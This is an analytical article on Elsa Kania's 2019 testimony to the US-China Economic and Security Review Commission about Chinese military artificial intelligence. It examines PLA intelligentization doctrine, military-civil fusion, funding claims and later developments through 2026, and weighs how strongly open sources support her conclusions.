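# Elsa Kania's 2019 testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission on Chinese military innovation in artificial intelligence

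## The hearing, the witness and the evidence

"Chinese Military Innovation in Artificial Intelligence" is the written testimony that Elsa Kania, an American researcher on China's armed forces, gave to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission on June 7, 2019. Using publicly available Chinese-language sources, Kania described what Chinese officers were writing about artificial intelligence (AI) and war, what their military was developing, and how companies and universities took part. She also covered the obstacles China faced and the risks to stability between China and the United States, and ended with recommendations to Congress.

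Congress created the Commission in October 2000 as an advisory body to monitor how trade and economic ties with China affect American national security. The Commission sends Congress a report every year, recommending new laws or government action where it sees a need. The June 2019 hearing was the fifth in that year's cycle. The official record, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019), lists nine witnesses, who spoke on AI, new materials such as graphene, and energy, including batteries and nuclear power. The Commission set aside ninety minutes for the AI panel, where Kania sat with Jeffrey Ding of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

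Thea Lee, one of the hearing's two co-chairs, said in her opening remarks that Beijing's efforts to secure a decisive advantage in these technologies "present a significant threat". Her co-chair, Robin Cleveland, warned that American universities and corporations could become "unwitting partners" in military-civil fusion, China's national strategy of sharing technology, money, people and facilities between its civilian economy and its military. Since both co-chairs already saw a problem, Kania could add detail and some sense of how much the evidence supported.

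### Kania and her earlier work

In 2019 Kania was an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (a Washington think tank), a research fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and a doctoral student in government at Harvard. Her biography on the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's website also lists a fellowship at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. She had studied in Beijing and worked for the Department of Defense and the cybersecurity company FireEye, and she did research in support of the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute. An earlier profile, GovExec's *Elsa B. Kania Biography*, describes her as an independent analyst and co-founder of the China Cyber and Intelligence Studies Institute. Many of these ties were to American defense institutions, and she wrote to advise the United States in its rivalry with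 China, urging investment in "our own innovation".

This was her second appearance before the Commission. The first was on February 23, 2017, at a hearing on China's advanced weapons, according to the Women's Media Center's profile *Elsa B. Kania*. She said then that China clearly had the potential to compete with the United States in AI, or even to "leapfrog" it, that is, to overtake it by moving straight to the next generation of technology. That November she expanded on the subject in *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), a report of about fifty pages, excluding endnotes, with a chapter of policy recommendations. In July 2018 she testified to the House Intelligence Committee on China's threat to American research.

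Kania's 2017 testimony came before the most important official statements on military AI. In July 2017 China's government issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which made AI a national priority. In October Xi Jinping, the Communist Party's leader, told the Party's 19th Congress that the armed forces should speed up "military intelligentization", their term for putting AI and its supporting technologies to military use and changing how they organize and fight to match. By 2019 Kania could cite national policy, whereas earlier she had relied more on articles by military scholars. She repeated her 2017 sentence to the Commission and wrote that the evidence of China's emergence as an AI power had since become "increasingly compelling". She was referring to Chinese research as well as official plans, but much of the new evidence on the military side was of commitment,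 such as speeches, plans, new institutes and new funds.

Kania continued to work on the subject after testifying. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's later profile, *Elsa Kania*, mentions a book due in 2023, *Fighting to Innovate*, and a dissertation on how militaries learn and innovate.

### The PLA and the reforms of 2015

China's armed forces, including the navy and air force, are called the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The Communist Party controls the PLA through the Central Military Commission, the top military command body, which Xi heads.

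In late 2015 Xi began a military reorganization that Kania discusses in much of her evidence. Its main purpose was to let the services fight together in joint operations. It also moved responsibility for new technology closer to the top of the military. The Central Military Commission gained a Science and Technology Commission, which started plans, funds and contests for "frontier" technologies. A new Strategic Support Force brought together space, cyber, electronic and psychological warfare. It operated alongside the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and the Rocket Force, which operates China's missiles.

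Kania calls the transformation of the Academy of Military Science "surprising". The academy traditionally wrote the PLA's strategy and doctrine. In July 2017 it acquired a laboratory arm, the National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology, with research centers for AI and for unmanned systems, and by early 2018 it had reportedly brought in 120 top researchers from across the military. The academy's president, Lieutenant General Yang Xuejun, was known for his work in supercomputing and came from the National University of Defense Technology, the PLA's main technical university. The PLA's similarly named National Defense University works on strategy, education and war games. Kania draws on all three institutions. An article by one of their scholars carries more weight than one by an outside commentator, but it does not have the force of an order.

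### The argument in outline

Kania's argument starts with the PLA's ambitions. Xi has told the PLA to become a "world-class" military by the middle of the century, and its planners measure themselves against the United States, which they call the "powerful adversary". She thinks they want to equal the American military and then surpass it. The commissioners questioned her about the word "surpass".

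Chinese strategists believe that a new revolution in military affairs has begun, meaning a change in technology and organization large enough to alter how wars are fought. They see AI as the PLA's opportunity. The PLA came late to the previous revolution, which rested on computers, sensors and precision weapons, so it has less old equipment to maintain and adapt and can put more of its money into the next generation. Three days after the hearing, Air Force Times' *Will China leapfrog the US in AI* (2019) quoted Kania as saying that this shortage of "legacy systems" was part of AI's appeal to the PLA. In her written statement, she also suggests that the PLA could introduce new systems faster than the US military.

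Having few old systems is an advantage only if a military can put its data in order and find people who can use new ones. Kania lists both problems among ten obstacles, but she thinks the PLA may still succeed. If it does, she writes, AI might upset the balance of power in ways that weaken deterrence and strategic stability, the condition in which neither rival has a strong incentive to strike first or to race for new weapons. She mainly advises Washington to invest in American strengths: research, education, openness to immigrants and new military technology. She also wants "carefully calibrated" protection against the theft and transfer of technology.

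Kania states the PLA's aims and beliefs plainly but hedges about results. She writes that the PLA "aspires" to surpass the United States and that its strategists "anticipate" a new kind of war, but only that the PLA "may even offset" American power and that AI "might disrupt" the balance. This distinction is easy to lose in a summary, and it matters because speeches and articles are good evidence of what Chinese leaders want but rather poor evidence of whether they will get it.

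### What open sources can prove

Kania says her research rests "entirely on open sources that are readily available". She says she did the work partly because the PLA studies American military ideas closely, while American strategists often pay less attention to Chinese ones. The statement posted as a separate file on the Commission's website has nearly 300 notes, and the revised statement printed in the official record has 305. Many notes cite Chinese pages by their original titles, so a reader of Chinese can check them, although a few links lead to Google's temporary copies of pages.

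Kania grades these sources by how "authoritative" they are, which in the study of Chinese politics means how closely a text reflects an official position. The body of her statement doesn't define the grades, so readers have to infer the scale from how she uses it. Some of the labels are tentative ("semi-authoritative", "reasonably authoritative").

Xi's speech to the Party Congress ranks highest among Kania's evidence. It is strong proof of intent because Xi commands the PLA and publicly told it to speed up its use of AI. But the sentence Kania quotes mentions no weapon, budget or date.

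The next type of evidence is texts that an institution has issued in its own name. In August 2016, the Central Military Commission's Joint Staff Department published a commentary on the "tremendous potential" of AI for planning and command decisions. This shows that the center of the military was interested in AI more than a year before Xi's speech. But the department was asking for an AI system for these tasks, which suggests that the PLA did not yet have one it was happy with.

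The PLA's National Defense University added a section on military competition in AI to the 2017 edition of its textbook *The Science of Military Strategy*, which it revised outside the usual cycle. Kania takes this as a sign that the PLA's thinking on AI was becoming more formal. But she cautions that new concepts directly guide training and operations only once they enter the PLA's "operational regulations", and that it would be "premature" to say the PLA had a formal doctrine on AI and autonomy.

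Zhang Zhanjun, a senior researcher at the Academy of Military Science and editor-in-chief of its journal, argued in an October 2017 article for "asymmetric autonomous operations" in future fighting at sea. His seniority makes the idea worth knowing about, but an article under an officer's own name is evidence of a debate, not of the navy's plans.

Technical papers and contests provide evidence closer to actual hardware. Researchers at the Rocket Force's engineering university published work on using neural networks, the kind of software behind most recent AI, to classify images taken from a distance. This shows that the missile force had people with the right skills working on a relevant problem, and Kania writes that such work "could support targeting". But a journal article can't establish whether any missile unit used the software. The Air Force's 2018 contest for drone swarms drew 448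 participants in 50 teams. That is good evidence of demand and of a pool of engineers, but not that a squadron could fly a swarm in combat. Patents have similar limits. Air Force Times reported that Ding, looking for a hard measure, cited a study of military patents but conceded that it was "not a perfect indicator".

Kania writes that every service of the Chinese military had begun to field unmanned systems, but she describes them as remotely piloted and says only some had "at least a limited degree of autonomy".

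Open sources leave out secret work, and Kania is sure that classified programs exist. They can also exaggerate, because companies and governments use them to advertise. Kania passes on some company figures with a word of caution, such as the 7,000 AI researchers that a state-owned electronics group "claimed" to have. When she mentions press reports of a classified project to build submarines with AI, she adds that the disclosure looks like "deliberate signaling". Near the end of the printed statement, she argues more generally that militaries have reason to put on displays because AI's contribution to military power is hard to see, and that some of these displays may be meant to deceive. She presents this as a danger to stability between the two countries, but it is equally a caution about her own evidence and would have been more useful near the front, beside her description of her sources.

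### Three versions of the testimony

The testimony exists as a posted statement, a printed statement and Kania's few minutes of spoken remarks. The argument is the same in all three, but some claims are stronger in one version than in another.

The funding figures, none of which is a measured total, are the clearest case. In the posted statement, Kania put China's state funding for AI at "hundreds of billions". The printed statement says "tens, perhaps ultimately hundreds, of billions", which lowers the bottom of the range by a factor of ten. Neither version names a currency, and a yuan was then worth about 15 US cents. The note to the revised sentence describes the figure as an approximation from her own knowledge of funding by the military, the government and private investors, although the sentence itself is about state support. In her spoken testimony, she gave a similar range, "tens,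 even hundreds of billions", for guidance funds, which are government-directed investment funds that combine state money with private capital. She said only part of that money might go to AI.

Other revisions make the text more careful. The printed statement adds that whether China will surpass the United States "remains to be seen". The posted version described "the PLA" as emerging as an AI powerhouse, and the printed one changes this to "China". This is a considerable change, since a country can lead in AI research and commerce while its army lags. New lines credit the United States with "significant advantages", including talent, and warn that recent policies could undermine them. A reference to a dive of 11,034 meters has been removed. The proposal on Chinese-linked organizations that recruit scientists in the United States is softer. It now recommends that the government monitor them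 "and/or" make them register as foreign agents "when applicable". The printed text also has more quotations from Xi, which strengthen the evidence on intent but not on capability.

Kania told the commissioners that the PLA's efforts were "nascent" and their course uncertain, but she had time for only one sentence on the obstacles, which take up several pages of her written testimony. She said the PLA might offset and even surpass the US military "in the years, perhaps decades, to come". The stenographer misheard several terms, so the transcript should be read with some care. The Central Military Commission appears as the "essential military commission", and "manned-unmanned teaming", the written testimony's term for pairing crewed aircraft with drones, appears as "man-to-man teaming".

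## What "intelligentization" means in Chinese military writing

"Intelligentization" is an awkward English translation of the Chinese *zhinenghua*, roughly "making intelligent". In her statement, Kania defines it as the development and military use of AI and its supporting technologies. She calls this her attempt at "the simplest possible definition" and invites alternatives. In a note, she lists other translations, including "smartification" and "AI-ification", and acknowledges that PLA authors use the term in a "sometimes somewhat inconsistent manner". Her understanding of the term had changed since 2017.

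Definitions of the word differ in scope. Kania's is mostly about technology, but a PLA scholar she quotes from December 2017 includes "people, weapons equipment, and ways of combat". On this broader reading, an army that bought a thousand self-guiding drones but kept its old staffs, training and chain of command would have AI weapons without being intelligentized. The PLA already had a term for the hardware, "AI weapon", which its official 2011 dictionary defined as a weapon that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically.

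PLA planners treat intelligentization as the third in a series of changes, after mechanization and informatization. Mechanization gave armies engines, armor and aircraft. Informatization is the PLA's adoption of information technology for command, communications, surveillance and precision strikes. In an air-defense unit, for example, mechanization provides the truck and launcher, informatization adds radar data from another unit, and intelligentization adds software that identifies the most dangerous aircraft and recommends or selects a target.

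Kania writes that the PLA must carry out mechanization, informatization and intelligentization at the same time, which is difficult but may let each help the others. A 2026 account of Chinese military modernization in Botswana's Daily News still lists mechanization, informatization and "intelligent technologies" as parts of a single effort.

### How the idea became policy

In August 2014 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, held a study session on military innovation. Xi told its members that a new revolution in military affairs was under way and that China should "narrow the gap and achieve a new leapfrogging as quickly as possible". The war he described was still informatized, as it was in the government's 2015 defense white paper, which listed intelligent weapons alongside stealthy and unmanned ones.

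The Pentagon's Third Offset Strategy, announced in late 2014, added urgency. It aimed to keep the United States ahead of rivals' growing arsenals through robotics, autonomy and AI. Chinese strategists feared that it would open a new "generational difference" between the two militaries. Major General Li Bingyan, a former senior editor at the military newspaper *PLA Daily*, studied the American strategy and proposed "light warfare", in which lasers and other directed-energy weapons would work with autonomous systems in sudden attacks.

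In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. The same month, *China Military Science*, the journal of the Academy of Military Science, held a workshop for senior strategists and researchers on what the match meant for command decisions. Kania says the win drew "high-level attention" and that PLA authors wrote about intelligentized war more often from about that time.

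The discussion began before AlphaGo's match. Pang Hongliang, a professor at the PLA's National Defense University, had published an article in *PLA Daily* that January called "The Intelligentization Military Revolution Starts to Dawn". The match, about six weeks later, gave people like Pang a demonstration that generals could easily understand.

At the hearing, Commissioner Michael McDevitt asked what the United States could learn from its response to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957. Kania replied that China had arguably had its own Sputnik moment, and gave AlphaGo as an example. Ding thought Sputnik might have led Americans to overestimate Soviet technology, and that their response perhaps raised the risk of miscalculation and war. His caution applies to AlphaGo too, since the match could change what Chinese officers paid attention to without being a good measure of what AI could do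 in a war.

Xi's call in October 2017 to speed up intelligentization turned a subject of seminars into an instruction. The 2017 edition of the National Defense University's textbook, *The Science of Military Strategy*, gives some idea of what the PLA's strategists thought it required. Kania translates and paraphrases five lines of effort:

- Plan from the top, with a roadmap covering weapons, theory and organization.
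- Master the core technologies, partly through research that combines computing with brain science and biology.
- Develop military theory alongside the equipment, with a "powerful adversary" in mind.
- Draw on civilian resources through military-civil fusion.
- Balance competing demands, such as learning from foreign armies while inventing at home, and improving steadily while trying to leapfrog.

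Kania's summary of these contains no budget, deadline or list of units, so it reads more like an outline than a detailed plan. She also acknowledges that specialists often give more weight to a 2013 book of the same title, but she thinks the later versions deserve more attention.

### The argument about speed

Some PLA authors expect AI to make war too fast for human commanders. Chen Hanghui, a researcher at the Army Command College, made this argument on a PLA website on March 18, 2016, three days after AlphaGo's last game against Lee. It goes like this:

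1. AI, and closer links between people and machines, will make combat faster and faster.
2. A human brain can take in and judge only so much at a time.
3. Combat will therefore reach a "singularity", a point past which commanders can't keep up with events.
4. Armies will then have to give machines "a great part of decision-making power".

The word "singularity" also appears in the title of Kania's 2017 report. She found similar forecasts in several PLA texts that seemed reasonably authoritative, though she did not consider Chen's article an official view.

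Chinese authors describe the change with three phrases borrowed from American debates. A human is "in the loop" if a weapon can't fire until someone approves. A human "on the loop" watches the system act by itself and can stop it. With humans "out of the loop", the system selects and attacks targets without supervision. If Chen is right, commanders would move from being in the loop to being on it, and perhaps out of it. Kania saw too little evidence to conclude that the PLA was likely to remove people entirely.

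Chen's argument is most convincing where events take seconds, as in shooting down incoming missiles or countering radio jamming. It is much less convincing for a whole campaign, because ships still need days to cross an ocean and a general deciding whether to attack usually has hours. Even when people can't follow every event, machines don't have to make the decisions, because officers can use software to filter the information or can set limits before the fighting starts. The argument also assumes, without saying so, that the enemy will hand decisions to machines and gain from it. If the enemy's machines are fast but often wrong, there is no reason to copy its approach.

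AlphaGo is weak support for the argument. Go has fixed rules, both players can see the whole board, and the winner is clear. A program can practice by playing millions of games against itself. A commander works from incomplete and sometimes false reports against an enemy who is trying to deceive, and political leaders may change the war's aims halfway through. War games offer some practice, but the software learns whatever assumptions their designers built in.

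Kania doesn't make this comparison in detail, but she worries that the PLA, which has no recent combat experience and relies heavily on theory, may underestimate how far a real war departs from its exercises. Some Chinese authors predict a "clear and transparent" battlefield, but she thinks AI might instead create "new sources of confusion".

Not all PLA authors welcome the loss of human control. In May 2019 Chen Dongheng and Dong Julin, of the Academy of Military Science, described human and machine decision-making as a "dialectical relationship", a Marxist term for two opposed things that depend on each other, and wanted a balance between them. Kania found that the PLA had no formal doctrine on autonomy, so Chen Hanghui's forecast was not binding. In November 2018 Wang Yonghua, a scholar in the academy's department for operational theories and regulations, was still calling for research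 into how AI would affect the way battles are won.

### Algorithms as weapons and as targets

PLA theorists describe modern war as a "system of systems confrontation", in which each side links its sensors, commanders and weapons and tries to break the other side's links. Li Minghai, whom Kania places at the National University of Defense Technology, expected this to become a "game of algorithms". One force could then do much better than another with the same radars and missiles because it had better software for recognizing targets, predicting the enemy's moves and assigning weapons.

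If algorithms decide battles, an enemy's algorithms are worth attacking. Major General Li Dapeng of the PLA's Naval Engineering University compared an enemy's AI to a brain, its combat network to nerves and its data to blood. He wanted the PLA to learn to paralyze the brain, cut the nerves and drain the blood. Two other authors wrote in *PLA Daily* in 2017 about making an enemy lose control of its AI, so that the machines would stage an "uprising". These are proposals for research, and Kania doesn't present them as existing PLA capabilities.

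The argument about speed is weaker for war than for Go, because an enemy army would try to cut a machine's connections and tamper with the data it learned from, which Lee Sedol could not do to AlphaGo. A force that has given most of its decisions to machines suffers more when the machines fail, particularly if its officers are out of practice.

### Does China aim to surpass the US military?

Kania wrote in her opening paragraph that the PLA wants to overtake the American military, not just match it. McDevitt asked whether this was her personal opinion or came from an authoritative Chinese source. When she said that Chinese writings were often explicit about it, he asked whether "think tankers" or government officials had written them. She named Xi, Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi and the 2017 textbook. McDevitt said he had been looking for a statement from "the lips or pen of Xi Jinping".

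Commissioner Kenneth Lewis then asked for a source for the same sentence. Kania traced the theme to Xi's remarks at the 2014 Politburo session and said it had been consistent since. She agreed to send the Commission's staff her sources in writing.

The best evidence from Xi is a passage that Kania's printed statement quotes from a September 2017 article by the state news agency Xinhua. Xi urges the PLA to build advantages in "some domains of strategic competition" and, as a latecomer, to surpass its "predecessor" by "turning sharply to surpass". Kania explains the last phrase as the image of a car taking the inside of a bend to pass the one in front. Xi is therefore calling on the PLA to overtake a rival in particular technologies. The United States is the obvious rival, though he doesn't name it.

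The words she quotes from 2014 are weaker, since they are about closing a gap and leapfrogging. Xi's goal of a "world-class" military doesn't settle the matter either, because a military can be world-class without being the best, and Kania wrote that the meaning of the term was open to debate.

In October 2017, Liu, then head of the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission, called intelligentization a "rare strategic opportunity" for China to pull ahead through innovation. But his commission's job was to fund new technology, so he had a reason to talk up its importance. The textbook also gives the aim as surpassing the current leader, which Kania describes as "implicitly the U.S. military".

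Together these sources make a good case that China's leaders want to overtake the United States in the technologies they expect to decide future wars. It is reasonable to infer that they also want armed forces superior to America's overall, but Kania stated this as if Xi had said it. RAND (2026), which analyzed more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-affiliated journals, described the goal as "matching or surpassing" the US military by mid-century. That wording leaves open whether China seeks superiority, which is what McDevitt wanted to know.

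Commissioner Roy Kamphausen, by contrast, called such ambitions "very logical and normal" for the world's second-largest economy, and asked whether leapfrogging might be "a fool's errand". Kania answered that the PLA was making notable progress but that "we shouldn't overestimate" what it had achieved.

### The concept in 2026

At another Politburo study session on July 30, 2026, Xi called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and further work on the network information system, to "gradually establish an intelligent military system", according to Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026). Building such a system is closer to the broader meaning of intelligentization than the process he had asked the PLA to speed up in 2017. Xinhua gave no date for completing the system, though Xi also urged the PLA to meet its goals for 2027, its centenary.

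The Central Military Commission has issued new doctrine since Kania testified. In November 2020 it put into force a trial outline for joint operations, the top document in a new generation of operational regulations. It has not published the text, so outsiders can't check what the outline requires of commanders who use AI. In 2026, officers were still writing about how to move from theory to practice. PLA Daily's *智能化技术赋能军事理论转化运用*, published that year, is about using intelligent technology to help apply military theory.

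The argument about speed has also survived, in a more elaborate form. Sheng Fei and two co-authors made it in *PLA Daily* on November 12, 2026, in an article that China Military Online posted as *把握作战体系智能化演进特征* (roughly, "Grasping how combat systems become intelligent"). They expect three stages. An army first adds AI to its existing structure to do particular jobs better, then reorganizes with fewer layers of command and partial autonomy. Eventually the whole system learns and adapts during the fighting. They also state the assumption missing from Chen's version, that an army needs intelligent technology because only more advanced intelligent technology can counter an enemy's.

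Sheng and colleagues write that people will move from "in" to "on" the loop and may end up "out" of it, yet they also call the human the "final arbiter". They reconcile these claims by having commanders set the rules of engagement and the limits of each machine's authority beforehand. Many small "micro-decision centers" would then act within them. This keeps people responsible for the rules, but it does little for situations the commanders didn't foresee. Sheng and colleagues recognize part of this problem, warning that even developers can't fully explain how some AI systems reach a decision. They want human checkpoints and an automatic return to human judgment whenever a system's confidence is low, though such pauses would reduce the speed that was the reason for using the machines.

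Official statements put more stress on human control. In March 2026 a defense ministry spokesman, Jiang Bin, said people must keep control of all relevant weapons, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). He was answering a question about reports that the US Department of War had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, so he had a diplomatic reason to sound restrained. Xi told a Shanghai conference in July that AI must always be under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), but he was speaking about AI in general.

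The PLA's own newspaper has told officers much the same thing for years. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles published since 2018. Articles that explicitly left the final decision or responsibility with a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while articles on AI rose from 967 to 2,513. The rate therefore increased only slightly, from about five per hundred AI articles to about six. Lim counted key phrases and did not classify each article by hand. He takes the results as evidence of the institution's official commitment, which can differ from what officers privately think.

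Lim sees a contradiction between that commitment and Xi's removal of senior officers. In January 2026 the defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the head of its Joint Staff Department. By then, five of the six men Xi appointed to the commission in 2022 were gone. The only member left besides Xi, Zhang Shengmin, made his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field. Lim argues that Xi distrusts his commanders and hopes AI will make up for them.

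The removals are documented, but Xi's motive is Lim's interpretation. The PLA's Joint Staff Department was already asking for AI to help with planning in 2016, long before the vacancies. Xi's July speech also fits the simpler explanation that he wants both modern weapons and obedient officers. Reuters' *China's Xi urges deeper anti-graft fight in military, Xinhua reports* (2026) quotes him as saying "the barrel of the gun must always obey the party's command".

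The PLA faces other pressures to adopt AI faster. Liu Zhen's *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* reported on a *PLA Daily* commentary that called the US-Israeli campaign against Iran a "turning point" for AI-driven warfare. An October article in *PLA Daily*, *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026), opens with Friedrich Engels's remark that new military technology changes how armies fight, often against their commanders' will.

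The AI that the PLA has shown in public so far is advisory. Semafor's *China's military unveils AI system for coordinating air strikes* (2026) describes software that helps commanders and pilots prioritize targets and allocate resources. This formally keeps a person in the loop, but human control in practice depends on whether the officer has the time and experience to reject a bad recommendation. The loss of experienced commanders makes that harder, even if Xi never meant to replace them with machines.

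## Military programs, military-civil fusion and the obstacles

In the Commission's printed record, Kania lists more than two dozen military uses of AI, from predicting equipment failures to guiding hypersonic gliders, which maneuver toward a target at more than five times the speed of sound. She introduces them as things the PLA is "exploring and/or pursuing", which could describe anything from an academic's idea for submarine software to its installation. CSET later observed that most analyses of military AI focus more on what states hope to do than on what they can do now, especially analyses of the PLA, which prefers to keep its technical capabilities secret.

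### Contests, demonstrations and laboratories

Some of the research was already old in 2019. The 863 Plan, a state program for advanced technology, began a project on robotics and intelligent computing in the mid-1980s. Within a few years, military researchers were trying out expert systems, programs that follow rules written by specialists. Kania says that Major General Liu Zhong of the National University of Defense Technology had used "what might be considered 'AI'" in his work on command software since about the mid-2000s. Some of the work that looks like a response to AlphaGo had probably begun earlier and been relabeled as AI.

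The Army held its first "Crossing Obstacles" challenge for ground robots in 2014, two years before AlphaGo's match. It repeated the event in 2016 and 2018, by which time the number of teams from universities, industry and military institutes had reached 136. Kania doesn't say how well the robots performed, so the number of teams measures only interest in the event.

The Air Force's 2018 swarm contest had 50 teams and more demanding tasks. Groups of drones had to race, search, scout together, carry out attacks and fight one another. The contest may have brought in new people, but the winners came from institutions the military already knew: the Air Force's own engineering university and Harbin Engineering University, which has a long history of defense research.

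China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defense company, flew a swarm of 67 fixed-wing drones in June 2017, followed by swarms of 119 and 200. Its partners were Tsinghua University and the company Poisson Technology. These flights are better evidence than a contest entry because the aircraft flew together in complex formations. But the growing size of the swarms is not much evidence of how they would perform in combat, where an enemy would jam the drones' radio links and satellite navigation and shoot some of them down. A military buyer would want to know how many drones the swarm could lose before it stopped working, and how autonomous the aircraft were.

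The Academy of Military Science's AI center is evidence of a longer commitment. Its staff work on algorithms, robot operating systems, chips, big data, and radios that adapt to their surroundings. A separate center designs and tests unmanned systems. Kania estimated that the institute housing both centers had several hundred researchers, who were starting to publish in Chinese and English.

The best-documented practical use in her survey is delivering supplies. In October 2017, the Air Force's logistics department partnered with the delivery companies JD and SF Express, which already used drones. Three months later, the department began trials in which the companies' drones carried supplies to troops in the field. JD was also developing a cargo drone that could carry more than 840 kilograms for up to 1,000 kilometers.

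The Navy's 912 Project, a classified submarine program whose disclosure Kania suspected was deliberate, is much more ambitious and much harder to verify. She thought fully autonomous submarines might remain a long-term goal, and that the Navy could sooner use AI to help crews make decisions and interpret underwater sounds. The press reports are a reason to watch Chinese submarine research, but they can't establish that a fully autonomous submarine exists. Her 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, *"AI Weapons" in China's Military Innovation*, was still mainly about how autonomous weapons could affect the military balance.

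In her posted statement, Kania credited the Sea Wing, an underwater glider developed by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, with a dive of 11,034 meters. That is a published depth of the Mariana Trench, the deepest place in the ocean. Most likely, someone writing about an expedition to the trench gave the trench's depth as the glider's. Chinese reports in 2017 put the Sea Wing's record at 6,329 meters, and Kania says the one used in the Arctic collected data down to 1,000 meters.

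The printed statement omits the dive. The mistake has little effect on her military argument that quiet gliders could help the Navy detect foreign submarines. Submarines stay far above the bottom of the trench, so a glider listening for them need not go there. But the mistake shows that Kania passed on at least one spectacular claim without checking it against a standard reference book.

### What military-civil fusion adds

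China has long tried to bring its civilian and military economies closer together. Kania traces this effort back to Mao's idea of people's war and says that "civil-military integration" (*junmin jiehe*) was a priority throughout the 2000s. Even so, bureaucratic barriers kept many commercial companies out of military work during that period.

Military-civil fusion (*junmin ronghe*), which became a national strategy in 2015, is more ambitious than integration. It aims to plan the civilian and military economies together, so that a city building a research park or a university opening a laboratory considers military needs from the start. It also covers recruitment, logistics and preparations to mobilize the economy in a war. Xi has led the Party commission in charge of it since January 2017. In practice, fusion differs from integration partly in degree, and many projects could be called either.

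Kania says that the PLA took much of the idea of military-civil fusion from the United States. Chinese planners had studied the close ties between American universities, companies and the military, as well as institutions such as DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds high-risk research. Some of what alarmed American officials about fusion was therefore an attempt to copy the American system.

### Following the money

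The largest funding figures in Kania's account come from guidance funds, which mix state and private money. A fund's announced size can be much larger than the sum it has raised. Kania lowered her estimate of state funding between the two written versions of her testimony.

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Fund, launched in September 2018, is an example of the gap between funding targets and money raised. Its backers planned to reach 100 billion yuan ($14.86 billion) but had initially raised 10 billion yuan.

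The fund was also for AI in general, which includes software for hospitals, shops and cars. Kania doesn't give a military share. If we assume for illustration that a tenth of the money raised went to companies that also worked for the PLA, they would have received 1 billion yuan (about $149 million), or one percent of the announced target. Spending on military AI would be lower still, because those companies would use some of the money for civilian products. Even if the true share were several times larger, the result would be a small fraction of the announced target.

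Funds for military-civil fusion are more relevant, though they aren't limited to AI. One national fund began in 2016 with 30.2 billion yuan ($4.4 billion). Kania cautions that most of these funds were too new for anyone to judge their results.

Her survey of cities also misplaces a 1.5-billion-yuan research park that the National University of Defense Technology was helping to set up. She puts it in "the Shunde district of Shanghai", but Shunde is in Foshan, in the southern province of Guangdong.

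A small team in Shenzhen may matter more than many of the funds, because it tells companies what the military needs. The Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission set up this "rapid response small group" to find commercial technology for defense. An April 2018 notice listed its priorities, including software to recognize targets at sea and a module to help people work with machines. A year later, the team helped run a contest for algorithms that process large amounts of satellite imagery. Kania considered this approach to be at an early stage and reported no purchases.

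### Companies and universities

Yunzhou-Tech, a private maker of unmanned boats, is Kania's strongest corporate example. At the 2018 Zhuhai air show, it displayed the Look Out II, a boat armed with four missiles with a range of five kilometers. The boat can navigate by itself, but a person controls the missiles. It is clearly a military product, but companies sometimes exhibit weapons that no one has ordered, and Kania says only that the Navy appeared "likely" to acquire some of Yunzhou's vessels.

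Yunzhou's M80B survey boat is less dramatic but better evidence of fusion. Yunzhou, a private company, developed it with a naval surveying institute and a center of the State Oceanic Administration, a civilian agency. A Chinese expedition to Antarctica took the boat along in November 2017 and used it.

The search company Baidu set up a joint laboratory with CETC to apply AI, big data and cloud computing to military command systems. CETC already supplied the PLA with such systems, but Kania doesn't name any software that the laboratory produced or any unit that used its work.

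The evidence about SenseTime, a company known for image recognition, is much weaker. Kania lists it among companies that had contributed to fusion or provided technology for military activities, yet she says only that its software for interpreting satellite images "could possess relevance" for the military. That is true of almost any good software for satellite images, including American products, so it isn't evidence that SenseTime worked with the PLA.

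The universities also vary in how directly they are linked to the military. Two have direct links. The Beijing Institute of Technology reportedly recruited 30 talented students for an "intelligent weapons experimental class", with senior weapons scientists as mentors, and Tsinghua was reportedly building a laboratory for military AI with the Central Military Commission's support. Kania's list also includes Xidian University for opening an AI academy, which is not in itself a military activity.

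At the hearing, Commissioner Andreas Borgeas referred to the "seamless synergy" between commercial, military and civic uses of technology in China. Kania replied that the system was "not seamless yet". She said Xi had to lead a commission on fusion personally because fusion needed a push from the top to overcome inertia. This is a good argument, and it applies to much of the evidence in her written statement. A city with a new fusion plan, fund and industrial park may be making rapid progress or trying to fix a problem that earlier plans left unsolved.

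Contracts are a better test, since they record what the PLA agreed to buy. In their report *Harnessed Lightning*, Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy analyzed 343 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020 and sorted them by hand into seven types of use, according to CSET's *IBM Watson Leaves China in Defeat*. Most of the suppliers were private technology companies, which supports Kania's view that the PLA was reaching beyond its traditional arms makers. Fedasiuk and his colleagues estimated that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, a large sum but far less than the hundreds of billions that people attributed to guidance funds.

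CSET summed up the finding as "extraordinary progress in procuring AI systems". The records don't include secret purchases, and a signed contract doesn't show that the equipment worked or that soldiers learned to use it. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, CSET's 2025 study of more recent contracts, found that state-owned defense groups and their institutes were still leading suppliers, but that many newer companies and civilian universities were also winning contracts.

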